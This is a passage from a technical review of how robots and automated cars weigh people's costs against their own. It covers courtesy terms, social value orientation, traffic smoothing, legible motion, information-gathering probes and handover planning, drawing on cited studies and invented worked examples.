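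A small weight on the car's own reward is enough to break the ties, which is probably why the car's failures fell to 10.3% at $\alpha = 0.2$. This is a reason to keep some of the robot's own costs in the objective even when the designer cares only about the person.

Robot arms may need such a term for a different reason. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023), in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an arm that tries only to spare a person physical effort can make long, awkward movements that feel unsafe. Their robot hands over a mug and scores each handover on three equally weighted parts: the person's attention and reaction time, the person's posture, and the robot's energy use. In fifty handovers with each of twelve people, the robot tried combinations of mug angle, distance and speed and learned which scored best.

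The distance and speed the robot learned each matched the stated preferences of nine people, and the mug angle matched those of seven. The researchers didn't compare this robot with a purely altruistic one, so the experiment can't show that counting the robot's energy helped. The measurement of comfort failed for one participant, who forced herself to concentrate and moved the same way whatever the robot did. Her behaviour gave the robot no information about her comfort, so it chose based on its own energy use alone.

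### The selfishness factor also changes the prediction

Surprisingly, the car did better for itself at $\alpha = 0.6$ than at $\alpha = 1$, where it pursued only its own reward. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the car predicting the human driver better. Their planner chooses both cars' actions to maximise the joint reward, then uses the human's half of the plan as its forecast. At $\alpha = 1$, the car therefore expects the human to drive however suits the car. When the human pursues their own lane instead, the car has to keep revising its plan.

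Changing $\alpha$ therefore changes both the car's objective and its model of how people respond. The improvement at 0.6 could come from counting other people's costs, from predicting their responses more realistically, or from both, and the study can't separate these effects. A cleaner test would keep the response model fixed and vary only the weight in the car's own objective.

The researchers argue that in this task their selfish car plans the same way as Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 planner, because the human affects the car's reward only through collisions and both models predict that the human will avoid them. If they are right, a leader–follower car would also wrongly predict that people will get out of its way.

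The same difficulty arises when a robot and a person move around the same room. *Planning Coordinated Human-Robot Motions with Neural Network Full-Body Prediction Models* (Kratzer, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2022) describes a planner that chooses both paths together, with one weight on the robot's cost and another on the person's. The person's cost measures how far their planned path departs from a neural network's forecast of their movement. A large weight on this cost therefore means both that the robot should disturb the person less and that the plan assumes they will adapt less.

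The team used 76 recordings of a person walking over to pick up an object, and placed a simulated robot where its path was likely to conflict with the person's.

| Relative weights, person : robot | Person's median path | Robot's median path | Workable plans found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 1 | 1.33 m | 2.97 m | 58% |
| 1 : 1 | 1.32 m | 2.72 m | 78% |
| 1 : 100 | 1.45 m | 2.34 m | 83% |

Favouring the robot shortened its path and lengthened the person's. Compared with equal weights, favouring the person lengthened the robot's path without shortening the person's, and the planner more often failed to find a collision-free plan that got both to their goals. No live person took part, so the extra 12 or 13 centimetres is the planner's prediction of how much farther people would walk, and real people might have refused the detour.

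### Courtesy compared with what?

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, propose that a car should count only the inconvenience it causes. A driver stuck behind a lorry has a high cost whatever the robot car does. The researchers therefore compare the driver's cost under the car's plan with the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation:

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\big\{0,\; C_H(u_R, u_H) - C_H^{\text{alt}}\big\}$$

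The second part is the courtesy term, weighted by $\lambda_c$. It penalizes the car for leaving the driver worse off than in the alternative, but does not reward the car for leaving them better off. Sun and colleagues justify this asymmetry with prospect theory's claim that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

They try three alternative situations:

- the robot car isn't there
- the robot car is there only to help the driver
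- the robot car carries on as it was, for example at the same speed

Subtracting the alternative cost does not by itself change which plan the car chooses, because at any given moment that cost is the same for all of the car's plans. Only the floor at zero can change the choice, and only if some plan would leave the driver better off than in the alternative. If the alternative is a car that exists only to help the driver, no plan can do that, so a courteous car chooses the same plan as a car that simply adds $\lambda_c$ times the driver's cost.

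The floor matters a great deal when the alternative is a car that carries on as it was. Sun and colleagues simulate a driver who wants to turn right onto a road where the robot car is approaching from the left. The following costs are invented, with $\lambda_c = 1$:

| Car's plan | Car's cost | Driver's cost | Total if the alternative is no car | Total if the alternative is a car that keeps going |
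|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 1 | 4 | 5 | **1** |
| Slow down and let the driver turn | 3 | 0 | **3** | 3 |

If the alternative is that the car isn't there, the driver could turn at once at a cost of 0. Keeping going then carries a courtesy penalty of 4, so the car slows down. If the alternative is a car that keeps going, the driver would have had to wait anyway, at a cost of 4. Keeping going makes this no worse, so the penalty is zero and the car goes first. A larger $\lambda_c$ would not help the driver, because it multiplies a penalty of zero. In simulation, the cars went first when the alternative was a car that keeps going, and yielded with the other two alternatives.

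Going first may well be right here, since a car driving straight on often has priority. The third alternative roughly matches the idea that drivers may carry on as they were but should not make things worse. Its weakness is that the car's own earlier behaviour sets the standard. If the car is already approaching a junction too fast, the other driver's alternative is to wait for a speeding car, so the courtesy term gives the car no reason to slow down.

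In a simulated lane change, all three alternatives are equivalent because the driver would have continued undisturbed in each. As $\lambda_c$ rose, the car left a larger gap and the driver braked less. When the driver started out faster, the courteous car merged behind them.

Sun and colleagues also simulated a car that had to use the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle. With a large enough courtesy weight, it backed up to block the car behind it, so that the oncoming human driver could pass undisturbed. The objective did not include the blocked car's costs. They say that this maneuver may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to many people at once remains an open problem.

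### Do recorded drivers behave courteously?

To test whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term, Sun and colleagues used 153 recorded lane changes from Interstate 80 in California. From 100 of them, they learned two cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning. Both included speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars, and one also included the courtesy term. Adding a term could not worsen the fit to those 100 drives, so the meaningful comparison was on the other 53. On those, the paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to what the drivers had done than those planned without it, and left more room for the driver behind.

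Courtesy may not account for all of the improvement, because adding the term also changed the other weights the program learned. Relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, the weight on speed fell from about 20,800 to 196, and the weight on avoiding jerky acceleration rose from 580 to 67,000. A car with those weights would merge more smoothly even if nobody were behind it.

The study included no live drivers, so it gives no evidence about how people respond to a courteous car. Sun and colleagues warn against simply copying the weights people appear to use, because a robot car may not need to drive the way people do. They suggest a designer might want more courtesy than people show, especially from a car with no passengers.

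### Selfishness as an angle

Psychologists have their own measure of how much people care about others' results compared with their own, called social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, apply it to driving. They express a driver's orientation as an angle $\varphi$:

$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

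Between 0° and 90°, this is the same trade-off as before, with $\lambda = \tan\varphi$. In the invented merge, the car would switch at 14° from cutting in to leaving a wide gap, and at 56° from leaving a wide gap to waiting.

| Angle | Psychologists' label | Equivalent λ | Choice in the invented merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | −1 | Cut in |
| 0° | Egoistic | 0 | Cut in |
| 45° | Prosocial | 1 | Wide gap |
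| 90° | Altruistic | no finite value | Wait |

Negative angles are the main addition, because they can describe a driver who will accept a cost to hold someone else back, which a selfishness factor between 0 and 1 can't. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) uses the same four types but writes each as a pair of weights instead of an angle. A competitive driver, for example, puts a weight of ½ on their own reward and −½ on other people's.

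Schwarting and colleagues use the angle mainly for prediction. Their program predicts how another driver would move at each of several possible angles, and gives more probability to the angles whose predictions are closest to what the driver does. It then solves for a Nash equilibrium, because in many traffic situations it isn't clear which driver should count as the leader. Psychological studies they cite classify about half of people as prosocial and about 40% as individualistic, so a model in which everyone is selfish would mispredict many drivers.

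The team tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges from Highway 101, against a baseline model that treats other cars as moving obstacles. The error in predicted position was 5% lower than the baseline's when the program modeled the merge as a game between egoistic drivers, 18% lower when it gave each driver the best-fitting constant angle, and 25% lower when it kept re-estimating the angle during the merge.

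In one of these merges, the program rates the driver in the target lane as egoistic at first, as more prosocial three seconds later when that driver drops back, and as egoistic again once the other car has merged. Someone's general concern for others is unlikely to change that quickly. The angle may also reflect things the model leaves out, such as when the driver noticed the merging car. The same doubt applies to the finding that merging drivers are more competitive than others. They are running out of lane, and they would look competitive if the model gave that urgency too little weight.

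These results concern how to predict people. Schwarting and colleagues tested their car's own driving only in simulation. When it had to turn left across traffic, it waited for two egoistic cars and turned in front of an altruistic one that slowed down. They suggest giving the car itself a prosocial angle to make it cooperative, but the recorded merges couldn't test this. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the best angle for traffic as a whole lies somewhere between fully selfish and fully altruistic.

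### What later tests add

Several papers from 2025 use the angle to generate or predict traffic. *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) generates difficult situations for automated cars and treats strongly negative angles as antagonistic driving. In *Smart prediction-planning algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle*, Rong, Wu and colleagues (2025) include other drivers' orientations in a program that predicts and plans.

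*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises the single angle because it fixes only the ratio between concern for oneself and concern for others, so it can't distinguish a reckless driver, who has little of either, from a selfish one. The paper also objects that drivers can take account of other people's safety and comfort, but hardly of their destinations, which they usually can't see. This objection also applies to Bansal's joint reward, since the car there knew which lane the human wanted, whereas a car on a real road would often have to guess.

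Tests of how live drivers react to a car with a chosen angle are hard to find. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review, notes that slow robots in controlled surroundings are much easier to field-test than cars. Researchers who want live drivers therefore tend to use simulators.

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) tested a version of the 2016 planner by Sadigh and colleagues with 20 people in a virtual-reality simulator. They took part in pairs and believed they were always driving near each other, but the other car was automated in half of the 40 main trials. Each person sometimes merged from a slip road and sometimes drove on the main road while the other car merged.

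People looked longer at the automated car than at the human-driven one, and felt safe less often at the end of the merge. Collisions happened in 11 of 400 trials with the automated car and 3 of 400 with a human driver, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thirteen people noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. One called the automated cars aggressive and reckless, and others complained of abrupt changes of speed. In response, five of the thirteen tried to get ahead of such cars, and seven became more cautious.

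This is evidence that a planner can manage most merges and still be unpleasant to drive near, but it doesn't show that the selfish objective caused the discomfort. The researchers had to change the car's dynamics and retune its reward weights for their simulator, and either change could have made the car's movement jerky. They compared the planner with human drivers, so it is unknown whether adding a courtesy term to the same planner would have made people feel safer.

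*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) uses virtual reality to compare two cars at a four-way junction. One never yields, whoever has the right of way, and the other imitates recorded human drivers in deciding when to yield. The two differ in much more than how they weigh other people's costs, so the comparison doesn't show how much weight a designer should give those costs.

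### Cars that smooth the traffic behind them

A car affects many drivers besides the one it merges in front of. If a manoeuvre costs the car 1 and saves each of 20 drivers behind it 0.2, it saves them 4 in total and is worthwhile at any $\lambda$ above 0.25, even if no single driver notices the help. In the traffic simulations of *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, courteous cars could also benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic.

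Stop-and-go waves are one such opportunity. In dense traffic, a small change of speed can grow as it passes back from car to car, until drivers well behind are stopping and starting for no visible reason. A car can absorb the wave by holding the average speed. The gap in front of it widens when the car ahead accelerates and narrows when that car brakes, so the drivers behind can keep a steady speed.

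Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. They controlled one car and told the other drivers to drive as in rush hour and to catch up if a gap opened. Stop-and-go waves formed by themselves within about three minutes, and the team then switched the controlled car to steady driving.

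The car held a chosen speed unless safety required a lower one. This rule had a similar purpose to a cost function that adds up everyone's fuel or time, but the car did not minimise such a function. In experiment A, an observer outside the car set the speed. In experiment B, a trained human driver followed much the same rule without automation. In experiment C, the car estimated the average speed from its own last 38 seconds of driving.

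| Experiment | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Heavy braking | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: automated, observer sets speed | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| B: human driver, observer sets speed | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C: automated, car estimates speed | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

The figures cover all the cars on the track, and compare the period when waves first appeared with the best period of steady driving. They are therefore closer to the method's best result than to its average. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) gives a 43% fuel saving for the ring-road work, which matches only experiment A. In experiment C, where the car had no help from an observer, the saving was 28% and slightly fewer vehicles got through.

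Experiment A worked best when the controlled car's chosen speed was 7.5 metres per second. At 8.0, the car was faster than the traffic around it, so it kept catching up and having to slow down, and a wave returned.

In November 2022, researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville by putting 100 automated cars into the morning rush hour. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project's general goal was to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient. The project has to estimate energy use from models of vehicle fuel consumption, so any saving it reports depends on how accurate those models are.

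Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report on one of the 100 cars, which used its own controller. Ideally, they would minimise the distance between the actual traffic and a perfectly even flow, added up over time:

$$\int_0^T \lVert x(t) - \bar{x} \rVert\, dt$$

Here $x(t)$ is the position and speed of every car, and $\bar{x}$ is the state in which they all travel at the same constant speed. Nobody knows that speed in advance on a real motorway, so the researchers aimed to reduce variations in speed instead. Their car calculates three accelerations: one that keeps it safe if the car ahead brakes hard, one that brings it to a target speed, and one that responds as gently as possible to the car ahead. It uses the lowest. The target speed comes from a central traffic planner or, if the connection fails, the recent average speed of the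 car ahead.

Speed variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind this car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back. The test used one car on one morning, and traffic ahead of a car can differ from traffic behind it for other reasons. But the drivers around it were ordinary commuters on a four-lane road, which makes the test much more realistic than the ring.

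On a road with several lanes, other drivers can fill the gap that the controlled car needs. If the car ahead alternates between 10 seconds at 10 metres per second and 10 seconds at 2 metres per second, a controlled car that holds the average of 6 falls 40 metres further behind during each fast phase and catches up during the slow one. Another driver can easily pull into that space. The controlled car then has less room for the next slowdown and may have to brake, which starts a new disturbance for the drivers it was helping.

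Stern and colleagues recognised that large gaps might encourage lane changes, but they couldn't measure how often on their single-lane track. To limit the gap, the controller in experiment C speeds up once the gap exceeds 7 metres, reaching 1 metre per second above the average speed when the gap is 30 metres. When the Nashville car has no information about traffic further ahead, its target speed includes a similar catching-up term. A car that closes gaps sooner leaves less room for others to pull in, but it also copies more of the speed changes it is supposed to absorb.

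## Rewarding the robot for being understood and for finding out what people want

People have to guess a robot's plan from how it moves, and the robot has to guess what they want or whether they are paying attention. Some cost functions therefore reward the robot for moving in ways that make its plan clear, or for acting in ways that lead people to reveal these things. This usually makes the robot somewhat less efficient.

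### Motion that people expect and motion that reveals a goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* argues that predictable motion and legible motion are different and often conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the goal. It is legible if observers who don't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. Roboticists had often assumed that a robot would make its intentions clear if it moved as people expected.

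Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn both definitions into formulas. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and write $C[\xi]$ for the cost that an observer expects it to minimise along a path $\xi$, such as the path's length. Predictability falls exponentially as this cost rises:

$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi])$$

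For legibility, they model an observer who updates their guess with Bayes' rule. Once the robot's hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer's probability for a goal $G$ is

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp\big(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\,P(G)$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is the goal's probability before the movement. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. A goal therefore becomes more probable if the hand has made more progress towards it than towards the others. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the movement, with a weight $f(t)$ that is larger at the beginning, when the observer most needs the information:

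$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

In an invented example, two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts 40 centimetres back from the midpoint between them. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. Its cost function adds 1 for every 5 centimetres of path, and the observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be reaching for either cup.

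| Path | Length | Predictability, relative to the straight path | Observer's probability for the right-hand cup once the hand is 10 cm forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cup | 41.2 cm | 1 | 58% |
| Diagonally out to the right, then straight forward | 44.1 cm | 0.56 | 77% |

The bent path is 7% longer and much less like the path someone would expect a robot to take to the right-hand cup. But an observer can tell sooner which cup the robot is going to. If there were only one cup, the bend would have no purpose.

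In scenes with two goals, Dragan and Srinivasa found that their optimiser could keep raising the legibility score by swinging the hand further out. But wider swings don't keep making the goal clearer to real observers, who may decide that the robot is malfunctioning or doing something else. The planner therefore limits $C[\xi]$. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) report that exaggeration made motion more legible to novices below such a limit, and that above it people became less confident about the robot's intent. Exaggeration can also conflict with caution, since the most legible path may pass closer to an obstacle than people expect.

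In the 2014 paper, 432 people watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each reaching for one of two objects. People were better at identifying the goal early from the paths with the higher legibility score. The paths with the higher predictability score came closer to what people expected for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A robot can only be predictable if its designers know what observers expect of it, and people who have rarely seen a robot may not all expect the same thing.

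### Filling tea orders with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested whether these differences matter when people have work to do. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which cup it was going for and collect the ingredients from bins of the same colour.

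Each person worked with three kinds of motion. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and could twist on the way. Predictable motion took an efficient path to the cup. Legible motion exaggerated its path towards one side. The main measurements came from an order in which the possible cups stood close together, so the robot's first movements were ambiguous.

People took longest to identify the cup when the robot used functional motion. Legible motion cut the time by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with it. Legible motion had no such advantage on another order, where the cups were far apart. Twelve people preferred the legible robot overall.

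The whole order took significantly less time to complete with predictable motion than with functional motion, but legible motion did not reduce the time significantly further. Some people guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained.

Two design choices affect how far these results apply to other tasks. The researchers generated several functional paths and picked the least legible, so the experiment shows how bad such motion can be rather than how bad it usually is. They also gave every movement the same duration, so the legible path's extra length took no extra time. An arm already moving at its top speed would take longer to follow the legible path, which could offset some of the benefit.

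People rated the legible motion at least as predictable as the efficient one, and some called it direct. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, deciding afterwards that they had expected whichever motion was easiest to work with. In a follow-up, 16 people only watched videos and had no goal to infer. They chose the efficient motion as the one they had expected about 70% of the time. Ratings that people give after a task may therefore be poor evidence of what they expected before it.

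### Plans whose first steps give away the rest

Sometimes a person knows the robot's goal but not how the robot will go about it. Someone may know that a robot is going to clear a table, for example, and still need to know which end it will start from. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan $t$-predictable if a person who has seen its first $t$ actions can infer the remaining ones. The score is the probability that the person infers them correctly:

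$$P_t(a) = P(a_{t+1},\dots,a_T \mid S, G, a_1,\dots,a_t) = \frac{\exp\big(-\beta\, c(a_{t+1:T})\big)}{\sum_{\tilde a}\exp\big(-\beta\, c(\tilde a_{t+1:T})\big)}$$

The numerator is the score of the robot's actual way of finishing, and the denominator is the sum of the scores of every way it could finish from there. Under this formula, the observer models the robot as noisily rational, with the same constant $\beta$ as before.

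In one of their layouts, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts with target 5, which makes target 4 an obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot starts with target 1 instead, people can be fairly sure it will continue 2, 3, 4, 5. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and, after the first stop on the shortest route, the best way to finish has a cost of 10 and the only other sensible way has a cost of 10.5. The observer would give the best way a probability of 62%. If a different first stop leaves options with costs of 10 and 13, that probability is 95%.

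The formula omits the cost of the first $t$ actions because the observer has already seen them. A planner that maximises only this score therefore isn't penalised for making those actions longer. When $t = 0$, there are no such actions, and the best plan is the most efficient one.

Fisac and colleagues tested the planners online with 200 people, who watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the rest of its route. The formula's probabilities correlated strongly with how often people predicted correctly ($r = 0.87$). People generally predicted best when $t$ matched the number of targets they had seen, although after two targets the difference between the 2-predictable and 1-predictable robots wasn't statistically significant. The 2-predictable robot's opening moves irritated people, and one complained that it "mostly starts out in the worst way". The researchers suggest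 optimising a weighted mix of several values of $t$. Including $t = 0$ would make the robot count the cost of its opening moves again.

In a separate in-person study, 14 people used a phone to steer a small rolling robot. A larger robot visited five targets, and the person had to reach the third, fourth and fifth before it did. People succeeded more often with the 1-predictable robot than with the most efficient one, and 12 of the 14 preferred it. The task depended mostly on predicting the larger robot's route, so the benefit would probably be smaller in tasks where people can wait to see where the robot goes.

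### Provoking a reaction to learn from it

A robot can also give up efficiency to learn about the person. It keeps a belief $b$, a set of probabilities for the things it can't observe, such as whether a driver is attentive. Entropy, written $H(b)$, measures how uncertain the belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\varphi} b(\varphi)\log b(\varphi)$$

Each $\varphi$ is one possible state of the person. Entropy is zero when the robot is certain, and highest when every possibility looks equally likely. Dragan gives an objective that adds the expected fall in entropy to the task reward, with a weight written here as $\mu$:

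$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R}\; R_R(u_R, u_H^*) + \mu\,\big(H(b) - \mathbb{E}[H(b')]\big)$$

The new belief $b'$ depends on how the person reacts, so the robot averages over the reactions it thinks possible.

Suppose a car assigns equal probabilities to the driver in the next lane being attentive or distracted, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the car stays in its own lane, both kinds of driver will hold their speed, so its uncertainty stays at 1 bit. If it edges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver has a 90% chance of braking and a distracted one has a 20% chance. The car's probability that the driver is attentive rises to 82% if they brake and falls to 11% if they don't. On average, the uncertainty drops to 0.60 bits. If edging over lowers the car's task reward by 0.2, the car will edge over whenever $\mu$ is above about 0.5.

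Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a car that plans in this way. They took a reward function learned from driving data and made a second version for distracted drivers, with less weight on avoiding collisions. The car then looked for actions that the two modelled drivers would react to differently. It nudged towards a driver's lane, braked in front of a driver and inched into a junction, although nobody had programmed those manoeuvres. The comparison car only avoided collisions and updated its belief about the driver from whatever it saw. In simulation, it sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones, or the reverse.

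Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The active car assigned attentive drivers a higher probability of being attentive than the passive car did, and assigned distracted drivers a lower one. Both differences were statistically significant ($p < 0.0001$). The paper gives no single number for the size of this improvement. The average probabilities it reports, 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, combine the active and passive cars.

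The experiment supports the idea that a well-chosen action can distinguish two kinds of driver. But the drivers were all aged 21 to 26, and each was either told to pay attention or given a game to play. Real drivers can also be tired, half attentive or stubborn, and a car with only two models would have to classify each of them as attentive or distracted.

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a robot that moves through a group and estimates each person's personality from how they walk around it. In simulation, active probing lowered the error by 29.2% on average compared with passive observation, and the robot's uncertainty by 79.9%. Because uncertainty fell so much further than error, a designer should check that the robot isn't becoming overconfident.

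### Leaving the telling steps to the person

A robot that shares a task with someone can learn about that person's goal by choosing which steps to do itself. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, using a robot that helps to cook one of 30 dishes without knowing which. Many of the recipes start alike, so the robot looks for "critical decision points", situations in which different goals call for different next actions. For example, if the ingredients for both a salad and a stew are on the counter, whether the cook puts the kale in the bowl or the pan shows which dish they are making.

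Robot and cook take turns, and the robot plans four moves ahead. Its cost function has two terms:

$$C = \lambda_1\,(\text{generality term}) + \lambda_2\,(\text{dissimilarity term})$$

The first term favours steps that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon or water. These steps are unlikely to be wrong, and once the robot has done them, most of the cook's remaining steps reveal which dish they are making. The second term compares the robot's current belief about the dish, based on what the cook has done so far, with the belief it would hold after a possible future. The researchers set the weights to 1 and 10 by trial and error.

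They tested the robot with simulated cooks on all 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average when nobody made a wrong move.

| Robot | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Both terms, using the history of the cook's actions | 0.70 |
| Maximises information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Seeks decision points but ignores the history | 9.46 |
| Follows its current best guess about the dish | 11.0 |

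The robot with both terms usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through a recipe, earlier than the other robots. The information-gain robot tended to take very specific steps too soon, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie in one demonstration.

Ghose and colleagues also tested each term alone. With only the generality term, the robot predicted the dish well but took needless steps, because it kept choosing safe actions when the cook needed specific help. With only the other term, it took few needless steps but predicted the dish poorly. Using both terms together did better on every measure than using either alone.

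It isn't entirely clear what the second term rewards. The researchers say it favours actions that change the robot's belief, but they define the formula as a cost to minimise, which would favour futures that leave the belief mostly unchanged. The test results fit the second reading better. A robot that acts on its current guess would waste few steps when the guess is right but would rarely find out when it is wrong. If that reading is right, most of the information in this design comes from the generality term.

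The simulated cooks never made mistakes, changed their minds or waited. The lack of waiting matters most, because the method relies on the person to take the next informative step once the robot has run out of general ones. A real cook might stand back to see what the robot does, or just name the dish. Ghose and colleagues argue that a spoken request would still leave out many details, and suggest combining language with their method. In their two demonstrations with a real robot arm, the method needed one and three extra steps, while the other methods needed between seven and ten, but one of the researchers played the cook.

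The same paper applies the idea to hide-and-seek, where the person wants to keep their goal hidden. This is possible because the information term does not depend on whether the person benefits from being understood. The seeking robot shows itself so that the hider runs, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes at a decision point. When a researcher steered a real hider robot, the seeker caught it in 27 time steps on average, compared with 51 for a seeker that only tried to get closer.

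### What a probe costs, and what the answer is worth

A probe may make the other driver brake, swerve or worry about a collision. Sadigh and colleagues didn't test whether people accept this. Their car backed off once it inferred that a driver was distracted, by returning to its lane, braking less or reversing out of the junction. But it had to begin the manoeuvre before it could tell, and distracted drivers were the least able to react safely.

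Probing may also change the person, so that what the robot learned about them is no longer true. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's style stays the same during the encounter, but acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car nudges them.

Some probes reveal things that people might prefer to keep private. Ji and colleagues want to use theirs to help diagnose autism, and ran a preliminary test with autistic participants using a computer game. A clinic can ask for consent first, but a robot that estimates the personalities of passers-by usually can't. The team recognised a trade-off between gathering information and keeping people comfortable, and tuned the robot to be less aggressive.

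In all three projects, the researchers adjusted the balance between information and other aims by hand. A less arbitrary method, from decision theory, is to value information by how much it improves later decisions. In the invented merge from earlier, suppose the car estimates a 20% chance that the driver won't brake. Its best plan is to merge with a wide gap, at an average cost of 3.2. If it knew what the driver would do, it would cut in on one who brakes, at a cost of 1, and wait behind one who doesn't, at a cost of 5, for an average of 1.8. The car should therefore accept a cost of up to 1.4 to find out. If it didn't need to change lanes, this information would have no value, but an entropy term would still reward the car for nudging the driver.

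A robot could make this calculation for every action by solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. Dragan notes that the solution would balance information against reward optimally, but that computing it is intractable for continuous movement, so the added term is used instead. Similarly, Dragan says that a robot would ideally move legibly because that leads to a better result, without needing a separate reward for it. *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, a thesis, proposes a middle course in which the robot reduces its uncertainty just enough to make a decision. For example, a car that would wait behind either kind of driver could skip the probe.

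These methods can set the weight correctly and still benefit only the robot, because they value information by its effect on the robot's own costs. In the merge, if the driver brakes when the car nudges over, the car learns that it can safely cut in. The driver's cost is then 6, compared with 2 if the car had stayed uncertain and left a wide gap.

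## Arranging a handover so that a short-sighted choice turns out well

A robot can also predict how someone will respond and use that prediction to help them. For example, someone who takes a mug with the most comfortable grip may have to change grip to put it on a shelf. A robot handing them the mug can hold it out so that the most comfortable grip also works for putting it on the shelf.

Dragan describes a robot that plans in this way. Its cost function is the person's own discomfort, both when they take the object and when they put it down. The robot assumes that the person is myopic and minimises only the discomfort of the moment:

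$$g^*(p) = \arg\min_{g \in G(p)} c_{\text{now}}(g)$$

Here $p$ is the pose in which the robot offers the object, which covers its position, its angle and the part hidden by the robot's own hand. Each pose leaves the person a set of possible grasps, $G(p)$, and $g^*(p)$ is the one that feels best at that moment. The robot chooses the pose for which this greedy grasp costs the person least over the whole task:

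$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\; \big[\,c_{\text{now}}(g^*(p)) + c_{\text{later}}(g^*(p))\,\big]$$

People don't always take the most comfortable grasp available, so a probabilistic version treats them as noisily rational about present discomfort alone. Given a pose $p$, they choose grasp $g$ with probability $P(g \mid p) \propto \exp(-\beta\, c_{\text{now}}(g))$. The robot uses these probabilities to average the total cost over the grasps the person might choose, and offers the pose with the lowest average.

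### Two ways to hold out a mug

Imagine that the robot has only two poses to choose from, and that each leaves the person two grasps. The costs are invented.

| Pose | Grasp | Discomfort now | Discomfort later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easier | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| A | Harder | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | Easier | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | Harder | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Three robots with different designs would score the poses as follows. The last column assumes that the person does choose greedily.

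| What the robot counts and expects | Score for A | Score for B | Choice | Person's real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present discomfort only | 1 | 2 | A | 9 |
| Whole task, person plans ahead | 5 | 6 | A | 9 |
| Whole task, person is greedy | 9 | 6 | B | 6 |

The robot that counts only present discomfort has the wrong cost function. The robot that expects the person to plan ahead has the right cost function but the wrong model of how the person will respond. It offers pose A, expecting the person to take the harder grasp for a total discomfort of 5, but the person takes the easier grasp and ends up with 9. Correcting the response model is enough to make the robot choose pose B.

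Adding noise doesn't change the result. With $\beta = 1$, the person takes the easier grasp 88% of the time in either pose, and the average total is 8.5 for pose A and 6.1 for pose B. But choosing B rules out the best possible outcome, a total of 5 in pose A, which only someone who plans ahead would get.

### How often people plan ahead

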